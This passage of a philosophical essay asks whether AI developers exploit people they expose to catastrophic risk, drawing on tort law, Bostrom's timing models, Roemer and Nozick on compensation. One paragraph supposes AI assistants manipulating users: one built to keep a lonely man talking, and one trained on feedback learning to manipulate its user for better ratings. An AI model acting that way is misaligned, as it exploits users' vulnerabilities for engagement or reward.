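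Gauthier thought a polluter can harm people without taking advantage of them. In his example, two groups live by fishing along a river, and the waste that those upstream throw into the water kills fish downstream. Gauthier held that as long as the groups have no other dealings, the people upstream do not better themselves through the people downstream, because they would do just as well if nobody lived there. This is the removal test again, and the widow's meadow is a reason to doubt it. But once the groups start to trade, he thought, the waste counts as a cost that one side has shifted onto the other, and fair terms between them have to take account of it.

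If Gauthier is right, people who pay for AI products have a better case that they are exploited than the farmer does. They are like a downstream family that buys its fish from the people who dirty the river. This result is slightly uncomfortable, because the farmer bears the risk without getting the product and so seems to have more to complain about.

Parasitism and exploitation may not be the same, however. Vrousalis objects that equating them would absurdly count people as exploiters if they are too sick or disabled to work and live on money redistributed from those who can. The objection works against any theory on which living at other people's cost is enough for exploitation. It has less force if the cost must also be shifted unfairly, since a disabled person may be receiving what her fellow citizens owe her. A developer who shifts a cost onto others can therefore make the gain that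 exploitation requires, but we still need a separate reason to call the shift unfair.

### Savings on precautions in court

Private law constantly deals with people who save money by being careless, and it draws something like Gauthier's distinction between free-riders and parasites. Cooter and Porat (2019) point out in *Torts and Restitution* that the law usually makes people pay for the harm they wrongfully do to others, but doesn't let people charge for benefits that nobody asked them to provide. So it tends to leave free-riders alone and make parasites pay, though for the harm they did and not for the money they saved.

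The law could in principle demand the savings instead. A remedy that makes a wrongdoer hand over his gain is called *disgorgement*, or sometimes restitution. In their 1990 essay *Remedies and Incentives in Private and Public Law*, Levmore and Stuntz treat what someone saves by skipping a precaution he should have taken as unjust enrichment, which is close to the argument about the tannery. But they find that no legal system relies on disgorgement to control careless behaviour, and they use an example to explain why.

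A precaution costs $50. If a man doesn't take it, there is a 50% chance that ten people will each lose $10, a 25% chance that five people will each lose $4, and a 25% chance that nobody will lose anything. The expected harm is $55, so he ought to take the precaution. If he has to pay for whatever harm occurs, he expects to pay $55 and will prefer to spend the $50. If he only has to give up the $50 he saved, and only when there is a victim to sue him, he expects to pay $37.50, so he will skip the precaution and save an average of $12.50.

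Disgorgement falls short here because people who create risks don't always create victims. Cooter and Porat (2015), in *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, propose correcting for this by dividing the savings by the probability that the careless person will be held liable. They acknowledge that this departs from current law. In the example, he would owe $50 divided by 0.75, or about $67, each time he was held liable, which comes to $50 on average. If the danger had only a 1% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, he would owe $5,000 for the same saving. After an AI catastrophe, collecting the damages would also require a solvent company and a working court.

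None of these writers denies that a careless person gains by his carelessness. Courts have been more hesitant to accept that people who were merely put at risk have a claim to that gain. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020), a man who had played video lottery machines sued the company that approved them. He said the machines were dangerous and the company should have warned players about addiction and suicidal thoughts. He wanted it to hand over six years of profits to everyone who had played, even if none of them could show a loss.

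The judges disagreed about whether he might have a claim for breach of contract, but they agreed that he could not get the profits for negligence without showing harm. *Waiver of tort is dead, long live waiver of tort!*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght, explains that damage is an essential part of negligence, so without it there was no wrong to remedy. It quotes a passage from the judgment stating that "the mere creation of risk" is not wrongful conduct. The court also saw a practical difficulty, because if a player needed no loss of his own to claim the profits, the first one to sue could take all of them. It left open whether someone injured by negligence might claim the profits.

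If the court's principle also held in morality, nobody would have a right against being put at risk, and the comparison with the tannery would fail. But the principle makes most sense where a court can still act after the harm has happened. A player who becomes addicted can sue later, but someone who dies in a global catastrophe can't, and neither can her heirs if they die too. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the people exposed have no claim in Canadian law to what AI developers save, but much weaker evidence that they have no moral claim.

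### Whether every driver is an exploiter

A driver could make the roads safer by hiring a man to walk in front of his car with a red flag. He saves a good deal of money by not doing so, and pedestrians bear the extra risk. If saving money this way makes him an exploiter, then nearly everyone is one, and there is little point in accusing AI developers of exploitation.

One difference is that drivers put each other at risk. George Fletcher, a legal scholar, argued in 1972 that people should be able to recover damages for injuries from risks they don't impose in return. Two pilots who collide in mid-air have exposed each other to much the same danger, but a pilot who crashes into a house has exposed the homeowner to a danger she never posed to him. Drivers are mostly like the two pilots, and many pedestrians drive on other days. The farmer is like the homeowner, since nothing she does puts OpenAI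 at a comparable risk.

Drivers also usually take the precautions that are worth taking. Someone who maintains his brakes, buys insurance and keeps to the speed limit saves only the cost of measures, like the red flag, that few pedestrians would want to make compulsory. By contrast, a haulage company that skips brake inspections to save $50 a lorry can plausibly be said to profit at the expense of other people on the road.

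On this view some polluters are exploiters, but that is hardly an objection to it. A company that builds its plant next to a poor village because the villagers can't afford a lawyer has chosen them for their weakness, and it uses their land and lungs to dispose of its waste. Calling this exploitation seems right. It is less clear that a plant exploits its neighbors if it would have polluted rich and poor alike.

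AI developers resemble the haulage company if there are worthwhile precautions they haven't taken. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts who apparently thought there were, since they expected cost-effective measures by governments and companies to cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by nearly half. If companies save money by not taking their share of those measures, other people bear the extra risk. The risk that would remain after those measures is harder to classify, because a developer might avoid imposing it only by not building the system. Here the developer saves what it would have had to pay other people for their permission, and nobody knows how much that would be.

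To their credit, the developers don't single out the weak, as the company that chose the poor village did. Their employees, their shareholders and their own children are exposed to the same catastrophe as everyone else. But unlike the farmer, the employees and shareholders can expect to be paid for their part in the enterprise.

### Customers and writers

The same person can be exposed to AI risk, pay for an AI product, and have written text that AI systems learn from. It is much easier to see how a developer uses her as a customer or a writer than as a person exposed to risk.

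Developers depend on their customers for subscription revenue, and can take advantage of them in ways that have nothing to do with catastrophe. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes exploitation as influencing people by taking unfair advantage of their circumstances, and warns that AI systems can do this to their users. For example, a company might design a chatbot to keep a lonely man talking because long conversations sell subscriptions. The company would be using his loneliness to make money from him. The risk of this kind of influence may also arise without anyone planning it, because developers train many systems on human feedback, and a badly trained system could learn to manipulate its user to get a better rating.

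Developers also depend on people who supply data and labour, without whom they would have no product to sell. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which analyses the moral failures of AI systems, raises the concern that data from users improve these systems and bring in revenue for their owners, while the users get no compensation. It raises a similar concern about the badly paid workers, often in low- and middle-income countries, who help to develop the systems. A woman who wrote a gardening blog in 2012 may have contributed to an AI system even if she has never used it. She still has her blog, so whether the developer treated her unfairly is a further question.

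American law has been more generous to people in her position than Canadian law was to the lottery players. Gergen's *Unjust Enrichment in the USA* discusses a case about Facebook's tracking of people's internet use. The court held that people could sue for the profits the company made from misusing their data, even if they couldn't show that the misuse had harmed them. Neither group needed to have lost anything for its claim to make sense, but the Facebook users could point to something of theirs that the company had used.

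If a developer paid the blogger a fair price for her writing, it would settle that claim, but she would be just as likely to die in a catastrophe as before. The farmer who has never been online probably has no data to be paid for. If OpenAI exploits her at all, it does so as the tannery exploits its neighbour, by leaving her with a danger that would have cost money to remove.

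## Whether the exposed are made worse off

A tannery that spoils its neighbour's field by dumping sludge on it clearly leaves him worse off. It is harder to say whether AI developers leave the people they endanger worse off, because the systems that might kill these people might also cure their diseases. If the developers exploit people and leave them worse off, the exploitation is harmful. If people come out ahead, the developers look more like the man who left the dying hiker better off by selling him water.

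### Worse off than what

Vrousalis uses an example about common land to show how much the answer depends on the baseline. Two people live off the land and get 5 units of goods each. One fences it off and hires the other, who works all day while the owner does nothing. The owner gets 100 units and the worker gets 6. The worker is 1 unit better off than she was on the common land, but 47 units worse off than if they had shared the proceeds equally, which would have given each of them 53.

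Vrousalis thinks the owner exploits her, but doesn't think he harms her in the usual sense. We could say that he does harm her if we measure harm against a baseline of equal shares. But we would need a principled reason for choosing that baseline, such as fairness or rights, and then the unfairness, rather than the harm, would explain what was wrong.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article's account, harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than she was and worse off than she was entitled to be. The second condition excludes ordinary competition. A baker who loses his customers to a better baker is worse off than he was, but he had no right to keep them. People have a much stronger claim to their lives than the baker has to his customers, so the harder question for the exposed is whether AI development leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

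### The grandmother and her grandson

Suppose an AI programme has a 5% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, and otherwise halves deaths from disease over that time. (The figures here are invented, and the example ignores other causes of death.) The programme lowers a 75-year-old woman's chance of dying in those ten years from 40% to 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20). It raises her 20-year-old grandson's chance from 2% to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01).

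So the same act makes the grandmother much safer and triples her grandson's chance of dying. If the chance of catastrophe is *r*, the programme improves the prospects of anyone whose chance of dying without it is above 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which is about 9.5% here. The grandmother would gain from the programme as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 25%.

Averages can hide this conflict. In a group of 25 people like the grandmother and 75 like her grandson, we would expect 11.5 deaths without the programme and about 10.5 with it. A planner who counted only expected deaths would go ahead, even though three-quarters of the group would be in more danger than before. The benefit to the group does not answer the grandson's objection that the programme puts him in more danger.

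The grandmother gains only if she gets the medicine. If she lives somewhere it never reaches, she bears the 5% risk and keeps her old risk of disease, so her chance of dying rises from 40% to 43%. Poor and sick people have the most to gain from better medicine but may be the least likely to get it.

Even if she does get it, she may have a complaint if we choose a different baseline. Suppose the developers could have cut the chance of catastrophe to 3%, and her chance of dying to 22.4%, by taking precautions they ought to have taken. She is much better off than with no programme but slightly worse off than with a careful one, which is roughly the hiker's position. Her grandson is worse off than under either alternative, since even the careful programme would have doubled his chance of dying, to about 4%.

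A developer might object to the "no programme" baseline because, if it had stopped, a more reckless rival would have taken its place, as Amodei fears authoritarian states might. Suppose the rival's programme carried an 8% chance of catastrophe. The grandson's chance of dying would then have been about 9%, so the developer could claim to have made him safer. This may be a good defence for one careful company. But if two equally risky developers would each have replaced the other, neither makes the grandson worse off than he would have been, yet his chance of dying is three times what it would have been if both had stopped. So when his complaint is against the developers together, the baseline should be that none of them goes ahead.

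All these comparisons are *ex ante*: they concern people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Whether people are worse off *ex post* depends on what happens. If the programme succeeds, the grandson is alive and perhaps healthier, and he seems to have lost nothing. If it fails, the grandmother is dead, even though the programme had improved her prospects.

Philosophers disagree about whether an act's justifiability to each person it affects depends on that person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante perspective) or on how things turn out (the ex post perspective). In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Sune Holm (2018) argues that the ex post perspective is still defensible. The ex ante perspective seems more useful here, since a developer has to decide before it knows the outcome, and after an extinction nobody would be left to hear its reasons.

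The two perspectives can also disagree about who has a complaint. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, in *Another Shake of the Bag*, distinguish worsening someone's prospects from merely having a chance of changing who gets harmed. If you shake a bag before someone draws a ball from it, you may change which ball she gets without making her more likely to get a bad one. The AI programme is different because it raises the grandson's chance of a bad outcome and lowers his grandmother's.

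### Forty years or fourteen hundred

The example counts only deaths over ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead and gets a much more favourable answer. He asks how people now alive would fare if someone built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human beings. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation than a person playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

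Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. At that risk, about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

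The grandson would gain enormously by this measure. Without superintelligence he might have 60 years left, while a 95% chance of another 1,400 years gives him 1,330 on average. His life expectancy would be far longer even though he would be three times as likely to die in the next decade. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, success would need to add only a little over three years to his life for him to gain on average. So it matters a great deal whether the medicine only gets him through the decade or also lengthens his life after that.

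The 97% figure depends on success making lives very long. Bostrom also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years, and by his formula the highest acceptable risk for the average person falls to 33%. It would be 25% for the grandson, who has 60 years left, and about 63% for his grandmother if she had 12.

The simple comparison also treats a year of life in the year 3000 as worth as much as next year. In his later models, Bostrom often uses a discount rate of 3%, so each year counts for a little less than the one before. At that rate, the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison falls from 97% to about 44%. That is still very high, but the drop shows how much of the case for launching depends on years of life centuries from now.

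People may also value extra years less when they already expect to have many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He allows for this in some of his models, and the results favor more caution. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. According to Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that how long society should run a dangerous but growth-boosting AI depends heavily on how quickly this value falls. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers mortality too.

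Building superintelligence now can be compared with building it later as well as with never building it. In many of the scenarios where Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best course is to move quickly until the system is technically ready and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers can then study the real system. A company that skipped the pause might leave people far better off than if nobody had ever built superintelligence, but worse off than if it had waited. Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should impose such a pause, since a badly designed one could drive the work underground or into the military.

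Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70, so that a catastrophe would take a great deal from a young person and little from someone past that age. He rejects this view, partly because old people often place a high value on staying alive. He leaves aside whether some countries would benefit more than others.

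In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for counting only people now alive and mostly ignoring what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also care about what will outlast them, and human extinction would destroy that too. Bostrom grants that a grandmother may want to wait for her grandson's sake, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, since the grandson may want to hurry for hers. This can't apply to future generations, because they have no older relatives whom hurrying would save.

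One defence of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in the online discussion is that the interests of existing people are only one part of a more plausible view, and worth studying separately. Bostrom likewise warns readers in his introduction to the online version not to fixate on the specific numbers. But even if we consider only existing people's interests, life expectancy doesn't settle whether they gain. Someone who would refuse the bet after thinking it over may reasonably deny that it benefits him. Häggström calls it paternalism to insist that such a person is mistaken about what he really wants. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, though that objection would apply even if everyone gained.

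### If nothing goes wrong

Suppose the programme goes ahead and the catastrophe never comes. The grandson lives with an extra risk for ten years and survives. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein would say he was harmed anyway, because the risk was itself a harm.

Thomas Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, sets out Finkelstein's argument and rejects it. Finkelstein says people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes such a risk lowers their welfare. We would rather not have a chance of being harmed, and she thinks frustrating this preference makes us worse off. She means an objective chance, such as the frequency with which something happens, rather than somebody's opinion of how likely it is.

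Frequencies are hard to use for this purpose because they describe groups. The grandson is a 20-year-old, a non-smoker and a resident of his city, and people in each group may die at a different rate. It isn't obvious which rate is supposed to have lowered his welfare. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denied that risk is a harm. Matthew Adler argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) that imposing a risk in this statistical sense should be neither a crime nor a ground for a lawsuit, at least if the law requires harm.

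Other philosophers think a risk might damage a different interest. John Oberdiek says it is a person's interest in having enough safe options. If someone lays a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of using it safely, even if none of them steps in the trap. Adriana Placani says it is a person's interest in having others respect their moral worth. As Rowe describes her view, someone damages this interest by aiming at a harm the victim hasn't consented to. That fits a would-be murderer better than an AI developer, who hopes there will be no catastrophe.

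Rowe objects that a risk cannot by itself interfere with anyone's interests. In one example, Beth points a revolver at Adam, who doesn't notice her. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a live bullet and the rest are empty, but the bullet is a blank. She thinks there is a one in six chance of killing him, and she wrongs him by pulling the trigger. But that chance exists only in her mind, and her belief doesn't set back his interests.

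To test whether an objective risk is itself a harm, Rowe gives Beth a lottery machine with 20 balls, connected to a loaded gun that fires at Adam if ball 13 comes out. He then imagines that a perfect predictor sees that a different ball will come out. A guardian who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the chance of being shot did Adam no harm in itself, and that only being shot would have harmed him.

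A natural reply is that real guardians don't have perfect predictors, and without one Adam's guardian would pay a great deal. Rowe answers that this brings us back to what people believe, which he has already argued can't harm Adam. But I don't see why this would make the guardian foolish to pay, and Rowe doesn't claim that it would. His argument shows that Adam isn't worse off after a lucky draw, but Adam's prospects were still worse before it, and a guardian has to decide based on those prospects.

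Rowe's argument covers only *pure risks*, which never lead to the harm they threaten and of which the victim is unaware. If Adam saw the gun, he might be terrified, which is certainly a harm. Kritika Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, similarly denies that risk is harmful in itself but accepts that it can have harmful effects, such as distress. Even if the catastrophe never comes, someone who lies awake after reading about extinction, or decides not to have children because of it, has therefore lost something, but a farmer who has never heard of OpenAI has not.

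The dispute matters in practice because many people think we owe compensation only to those we have harmed. David McCarthy disagrees and would hold people liable for imposing the risk itself. Toby Handfield and Trevor Pisciotta defend his proposal in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* and report that Perry had criticised closely related ideas for fitting negligence law poorly. The ruling against the Canadian lottery players suggests that Perry was at least partly right about the law.

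Rowe's view would make it difficult to accuse developers of harmful exploitation after a safe outcome, at least on behalf of the farmer. They could still be guilty of exploitation, because the hiker's case shows that a person can exploit someone without leaving her worse off.

### Leaving with a fair share

The economist John Roemer offers a test that doesn't require us to identify a harm to anyone in particular. It asks what would happen if a group left society. In Roemer's *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation* (1992), the rest of society exploits a group if three conditions hold:

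1. The group would be better off if it left with an equal share per head of society's productive property.
2. The rest would be worse off if they left with their own equal share per head.
3. The rest would be worse off if the group left with only what it now owns.

Roemer designed the test for capitalism. Workers who left with their share of the machines could work for themselves, while the factory owners would lose both their extra machines and their workers. To apply the test to AI, we can separate the developers and their investors from everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes that the definition doesn't allow a neutral group, so customers have to be grouped with people who have never been online.

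Nobody can escape a global catastrophe the way a worker can leave a factory. If the farmer merely stopped trading with the rest of the world, an AI disaster could still kill her. She might well be better off with an equal share of the world's machinery and data centres, which would meet Roemer's first condition, but only because she would be richer. She would meet it for the same reason even if the developers' product posed no risk to her.

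To apply the condition to risk, we have to imagine that people who leave go somewhere out of danger, such as an island that no AI system could affect. The grandson would then be better off leaving, because his chance of dying would be 2% instead of 6%. His grandmother would be worse off, because hers would be 40% instead of 24%, unless the islanders could produce the new medicine without running the same risk. The condition therefore gives different results for different people, as the comparison of their prospects did.

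Roemer has another version of the test, for *feudal exploitation*, which fits imposed risk better. In this version people leave with what they already own, so no redistribution confuses the result. Serfs had to work for their lord or pay him rent in return for protection. If the protection was worth nothing, they would have been better off leaving with their own land and labour. The grandson is in a similar position, since he would do better if the developers left him out of their plans.

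The second condition is easy to meet. If the developers and their investors withdrew with only an equal share of the world's property, they would lose most of their wealth and all their customers. The same is true of almost any rich group, including the owners of a perfectly safe soap company, so this condition doesn't help us assess the risk.

The developers would also be worse off if everyone else left with what they now own, as the third condition requires, because nobody would remain to buy subscriptions, supply electricity or make chips. But these losses come from losing customers and suppliers. As with the removal test, the developers would lose nothing if everyone kept trading with them from somewhere safe.

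The tannery case gives a different result because the tannery would have to start paying for a pit if its neighbour left and took his land with him. An AI developer has no similar need for the land of the people it puts at risk. The test may still find that developers exploit the rest of society, but not because of the risk. To keep the comparison with the tannery, one would have to say that people own something like a right to refuse the risk, which is not productive property in Roemer's sense.

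The developers may be exploiting people even if their case fails Roemer's test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation*, Roemer's 1982 book presents his conditions as necessary and sufficient for exploitation, but two articles he published that year present them only as sufficient. Vrousalis doubts that any test based on the distribution of property can cover every case. If a man finds a woman in a pit and will pull her out only if she signs a sweatshop contract, he exploits her, and we can see this without knowing what either of them owns.

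The version in Roemer's book adds that the rest of society must dominate the group. This condition, which critics call ad hoc, fits imposed risk better than the three about withdrawal. A developer that can put the farmer's life at risk has power over her whether or not it would be worse off if she withdrew.

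## What a fair share would be when nobody bargained

The hiker could complain that the price she agreed to pay for water was too high, but the people exposed to AI risk never agreed to any price. For Ferguson, the duty to offer fair terms depends on an actual transaction, so a developer could say that he owes these people no particular share. One reply, found in Robert Nozick's discussion of compensation, is that someone who takes a thing without asking and then pays for it has in effect set the price himself.

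### Why paying for the loss isn't enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considers a rule under which anyone may infringe another person's rights without asking, provided he pays *full compensation*, which is enough to leave the victim exactly as well off, by her own judgment, as if he had left her alone. At first, nobody seems to lose under this rule or have reason to object to it.

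Suppose someone would pay up to $*n* for permission to do something to you, and you would accept no less than $*m*. If *n* is larger than *m*, any price in between leaves both of you better off, and the difference between *n* and *m* is the surplus. If they go ahead without asking and compensate you fully, they pay $*m*, which leaves you exactly as well off as before, and they keep the whole surplus. The result is the same as if the two of you had bargained and you had been forced to accept your lowest price.

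Nozick doesn't say what the price should have been, and he thinks nobody has an acceptable theory of fair prices. He complains that nobody has given a reason why every exchange should take place at the price one side likes best. A rule with that result divides the gains in an "unfair and arbitrary" way.

Calling $*m* unfair may seem odd when we don't know what would be fair. Many people in ordinary markets sell for little more than the least they would accept, and their buyers haven't obviously wronged them. So the argument is stronger against the rule than against any particular payment. Competition might drive a seller's price down to $*m*, but under the rule she gets $*m* regardless of competition, because the buyer never had to ask her.

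Nozick also notices that $*m* can rise when an owner learns that other people would pay a great deal for her property. She may start to value it at that price, and a smaller sum would then no longer leave her as well off as before. A farmer, for example, might accept $10,000 for bearing a risk until she hears what the risk is worth to the company. To find her real $*m*, we would have to separate what she wants from what she knows about other people's offers, and Nozick says nobody has worked out how to do that.

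Nozick contrasts full compensation with *market compensation*, the usually higher amount the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated beforehand. The best way to discover that amount is to hold the negotiation, and he expects any other method to be clumsy and very inaccurate, partly because of fear. A man who hears that his neighbour collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger warned the man that he might break his arm next month, and would pay him $2,000 if he did, the man would spend the month afraid. People see fear differently once it is over, so a price worked out afterwards can easily differ from what he would have demanded before.

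### Four payments for one risk

Suppose a firm can save $50,000 by exposing a woman to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and she would accept that risk for $10,000. (That is $10 million per expected death, close to the figures American regulators use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.) The surplus is $40,000. The firm doesn't ask her, but it may pay her something.

| Payment | The woman | The firm | Firm's gain as a share of the surplus |
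|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 down | $50,000 up | 125% |
| $10,000 | level | $40,000 up | 100% |
| $12,000 | $2,000 up | $38,000 up | 95% |
| $30,000 | $20,000 up | $20,000 up | 50% |

If the firm pays nothing, it makes her worse off ex ante and takes more than the entire surplus. If it pays $10,000, it no longer worsens her prospects, but Nozick's complaint still applies. If it pays $12,000, both sides gain, as both did when the hiker bought her water. An imposed risk can therefore have the same structure as mutually beneficial exploitation, except that the victim never agreed to it.

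She can use this to answer the developer who says he owes fair terms only to people he deals with. If she had a right to refuse, the firm needed her permission, and the only proper way to get it was to deal with her, so the lack of a deal is no excuse.

### Splitting the difference

An obvious suggestion is to divide the surplus equally, which means paying her $30,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article illustrates equal division with a used television. The seller wants at least $50 and the buyer would pay up to $100, so a price of $75 leaves each $25 better off.

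The mathematician John Nash reached the same result with a different argument in 1950. He argued that rational bargainers would choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have if the talks failed. At a price of *p*, the product here is (50,000 − *p*) × (*p* − 10,000). It is 76 million at $12,000 and peaks at 400 million at $30,000.

But Nash multiplied gains in satisfaction rather than in dollars, which changes the answer when one side is poor. Suppose every dollar matters equally to the firm, while the woman's satisfaction rises only with the square root of her gain, because the first few thousand dollars matter most to her. Nash's solution then gives her about $23,300. A rival solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives her about $25,300 on the same assumptions. She gets less than half the surplus under either,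 because she is more eager to secure a modest sum than to hold out for a large one. That is probably a good prediction of how they would bargain, but it is a rather perverse standard of fairness, since exploiters are supposed to be people who profit from that sort of need.

Nash's solution also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the firm must then leave her alone, she gets $30,000 in the simple version. If it may expose her to the risk anyway, it has no reason to pay her anything. She could offer to pay the firm to stop, but she probably wouldn't offer much more than $10,000, and the firm would want at least $50,000. So Nash's solution gives her either $30,000 or nothing, depending on whether she has a right to refuse. We can't use bargaining theory to decide whether she has that right. Nozick can object to the division because he has already assumed that she has it.

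An equal split gives strange results when one side has far more at stake. The hiker valued her life at $1 million, so an equal split would let the stranger charge her about $500,000 for the bottle. If the risk saved the firm $50 million instead of $50,000, an equal split would pay the woman about $25 million for a risk she would accept for $10,000. It is hard to see her as exploited if she received only $1 million.

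Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, uses his bus fare to illustrate another difficulty. A return ticket costs him, say, $5 every day, but its value to him changes with the weather and with whether he has a class to teach. If fairness required an equal split, or any other fixed division of the gains, the fare would have to change too. Since it doesn't, either he or the bus company gets an unfair share nearly every morning, and usually nobody can tell which. This is a good reason not to call every departure from an equal split exploitation. But a firm that pays nothing can't use this argument, because everybody can tell that the firm got too much.

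### A market in permission

Wertheimer thought a fair price was the one an informed buyer and an informed seller would reach in a competitive market if neither was under pressure. At that price, neither takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. This standard does not depend on how the surplus is divided. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

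This standard gives a sensible result for the hiker, since $1,000 is far more than bottled water would sell for in a competitive market, even in a desert. Ferguson has reservations about the details. Gathering information can take effort, and people who make that effort may be entitled to profit from what they learn. Some pressure is also harmless. If a man will pay more for an apple because he skipped breakfast, the seller needn't limit the price to what he would have paid on a full stomach. Ferguson suggests that on the most charitable version of Wertheimer's view, the fair price is what the price would be in a just market.

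Something like a market in risk already exists. Employers often have to pay extra to fill risky jobs, and a company that wants to build a hazardous plant can look for a town willing to have it. Suppose the firm in the example needs permission from any one of a thousand households. The households compete, and the price falls to about $10,000, or lower if some of them mind the risk less. The same payment that Nozick found arbitrary would then be fair by Wertheimer's standard. If several firms all need the same household, the price rises towards $50,000. So the market price depends on which side has to compete, and we can't observe it where no market has ever existed.

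A risk to everyone poses a harder problem than a missing market, because the people exposed to it could not compete to sell their permission even if somebody set up a market. A developer would need permission from everybody, so it could not buy only from the people who mind extinction least. Wages for dangerous work don't supply the missing price either, because the people who accept them chose the work and presumably mind danger less than those who didn't.

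### The last person to sign

Suppose a firm can save $50 million by exposing 1,000 people to a risk that each would accept for $10,000, and it needs all of them to agree. It offers $30,000 each, and 999 people accept. The firm would still gain by paying the last person anything up to $20.03 million. If she demands $20 million, she looks more like the man with the water than like a victim. Everyone can see the advantage of signing last, so they may all wait, and a deal that would benefit everyone can fall through.

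One could use Nash's solution to work out what each party ought to receive, but the shares depend on how we count the parties. The solution maximizes the product of the gains, which is largest here when all the parties gain equally. If the firm and the 1,000 people each count as a party, each gains about $40,000, so the firm keeps a tiny fraction of the $40 million surplus. If the 1,000 people formed an association that bargained as one party, the firm would keep half, or $20 million. With eight billion people exposed, the developer's share would be practically nothing if we count them separately and half if we count them as one party. I can't see anything in the idea of a fair bargain that determines how to count them.

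Some people would refuse at any price. For them there is no $*m*, so there is no surplus to divide and no market compensation to estimate. Other people would pay for the project to go ahead. The grandmother whom the AI programme made safer is one of them, and an equal split would require her to pay the developer.

Among people who would accept money for a risk, the poor will generally ask for less. If everyone on Earth wanted $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand risk, getting their permission would cost $80 trillion, about eighty times the $1 trillion at which investors may value Anthropic. If everyone wanted $100, as a very poor farmer might, it would cost $800 billion. A standard based on what people would accept therefore makes it cheaper to endanger the poor. At $80 trillion there may be no surplus to divide, because the developers, and perhaps everyone else who stands to gain, might not be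 willing to pay that much.

Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, argues that such difficulties arise because Nozick treats each risky act as an isolated event between two people. In ordinary life, drivers endanger one another, and everyone bears risks from many sources at once. Rabinowitz prefers public rules about who may take which risks, judged by their overall results, with democratic procedures for deciding who makes the rules.

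This is much more practical than asking what each of eight billion people would have charged. It also allows for a woman who would accept one risk for $10,000 but want far more for the fifth. But her own price no longer matters, and a majority could vote to set the price at zero.

For a risk to everyone, then, none of these standards gives a single fair payment, but a payment of $0 is easier to judge. If a woman has a right to refuse a risk and would have charged something to accept it, then equal division, Nash's solution, Wertheimer's market and market compensation all require the firm to pay her. If it pays her nothing, she can know that her share is unfair without knowing what a fair share would be. A developer who has paid her no money would have to argue that she had no such right, or that he has compensated her in some other way, perhaps with better medicine.

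### When a court sets the price

Judges regularly have to price things that people took without asking. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what belongs to someone. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take it without buying it at a price the owner accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take it without the owner's consent but must pay a price set by a court or official. A property rule normally protects a house against the neighbours, but a liability rule applies if the government wants the land for a road.

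Calabresi and Melamed used the example of a park to explain why a society might want liability rules. A thousand people own plots of land that they value at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each for a park there, or $10 million in all. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it may never happen, because each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the extra $2 million. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land and pay each owner $8,000.

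The town also keeps the whole $2 million. The rule that defeats the holdouts produces the division Nozick objected to. A court could avoid this by awarding the owners more than they lost, but it would then need some idea of a fair price.

English judges have sometimes tried to work out a fair price by imagining a negotiation. The UK Supreme Court reviews the history in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). In 1914 the judge Lord Shaw gave the example of a man who takes a horse from a livery stable without permission and brings it back healthier for the exercise. The owner has lost nothing in the ordinary sense, but the rider still owes him the price of hiring a horse.

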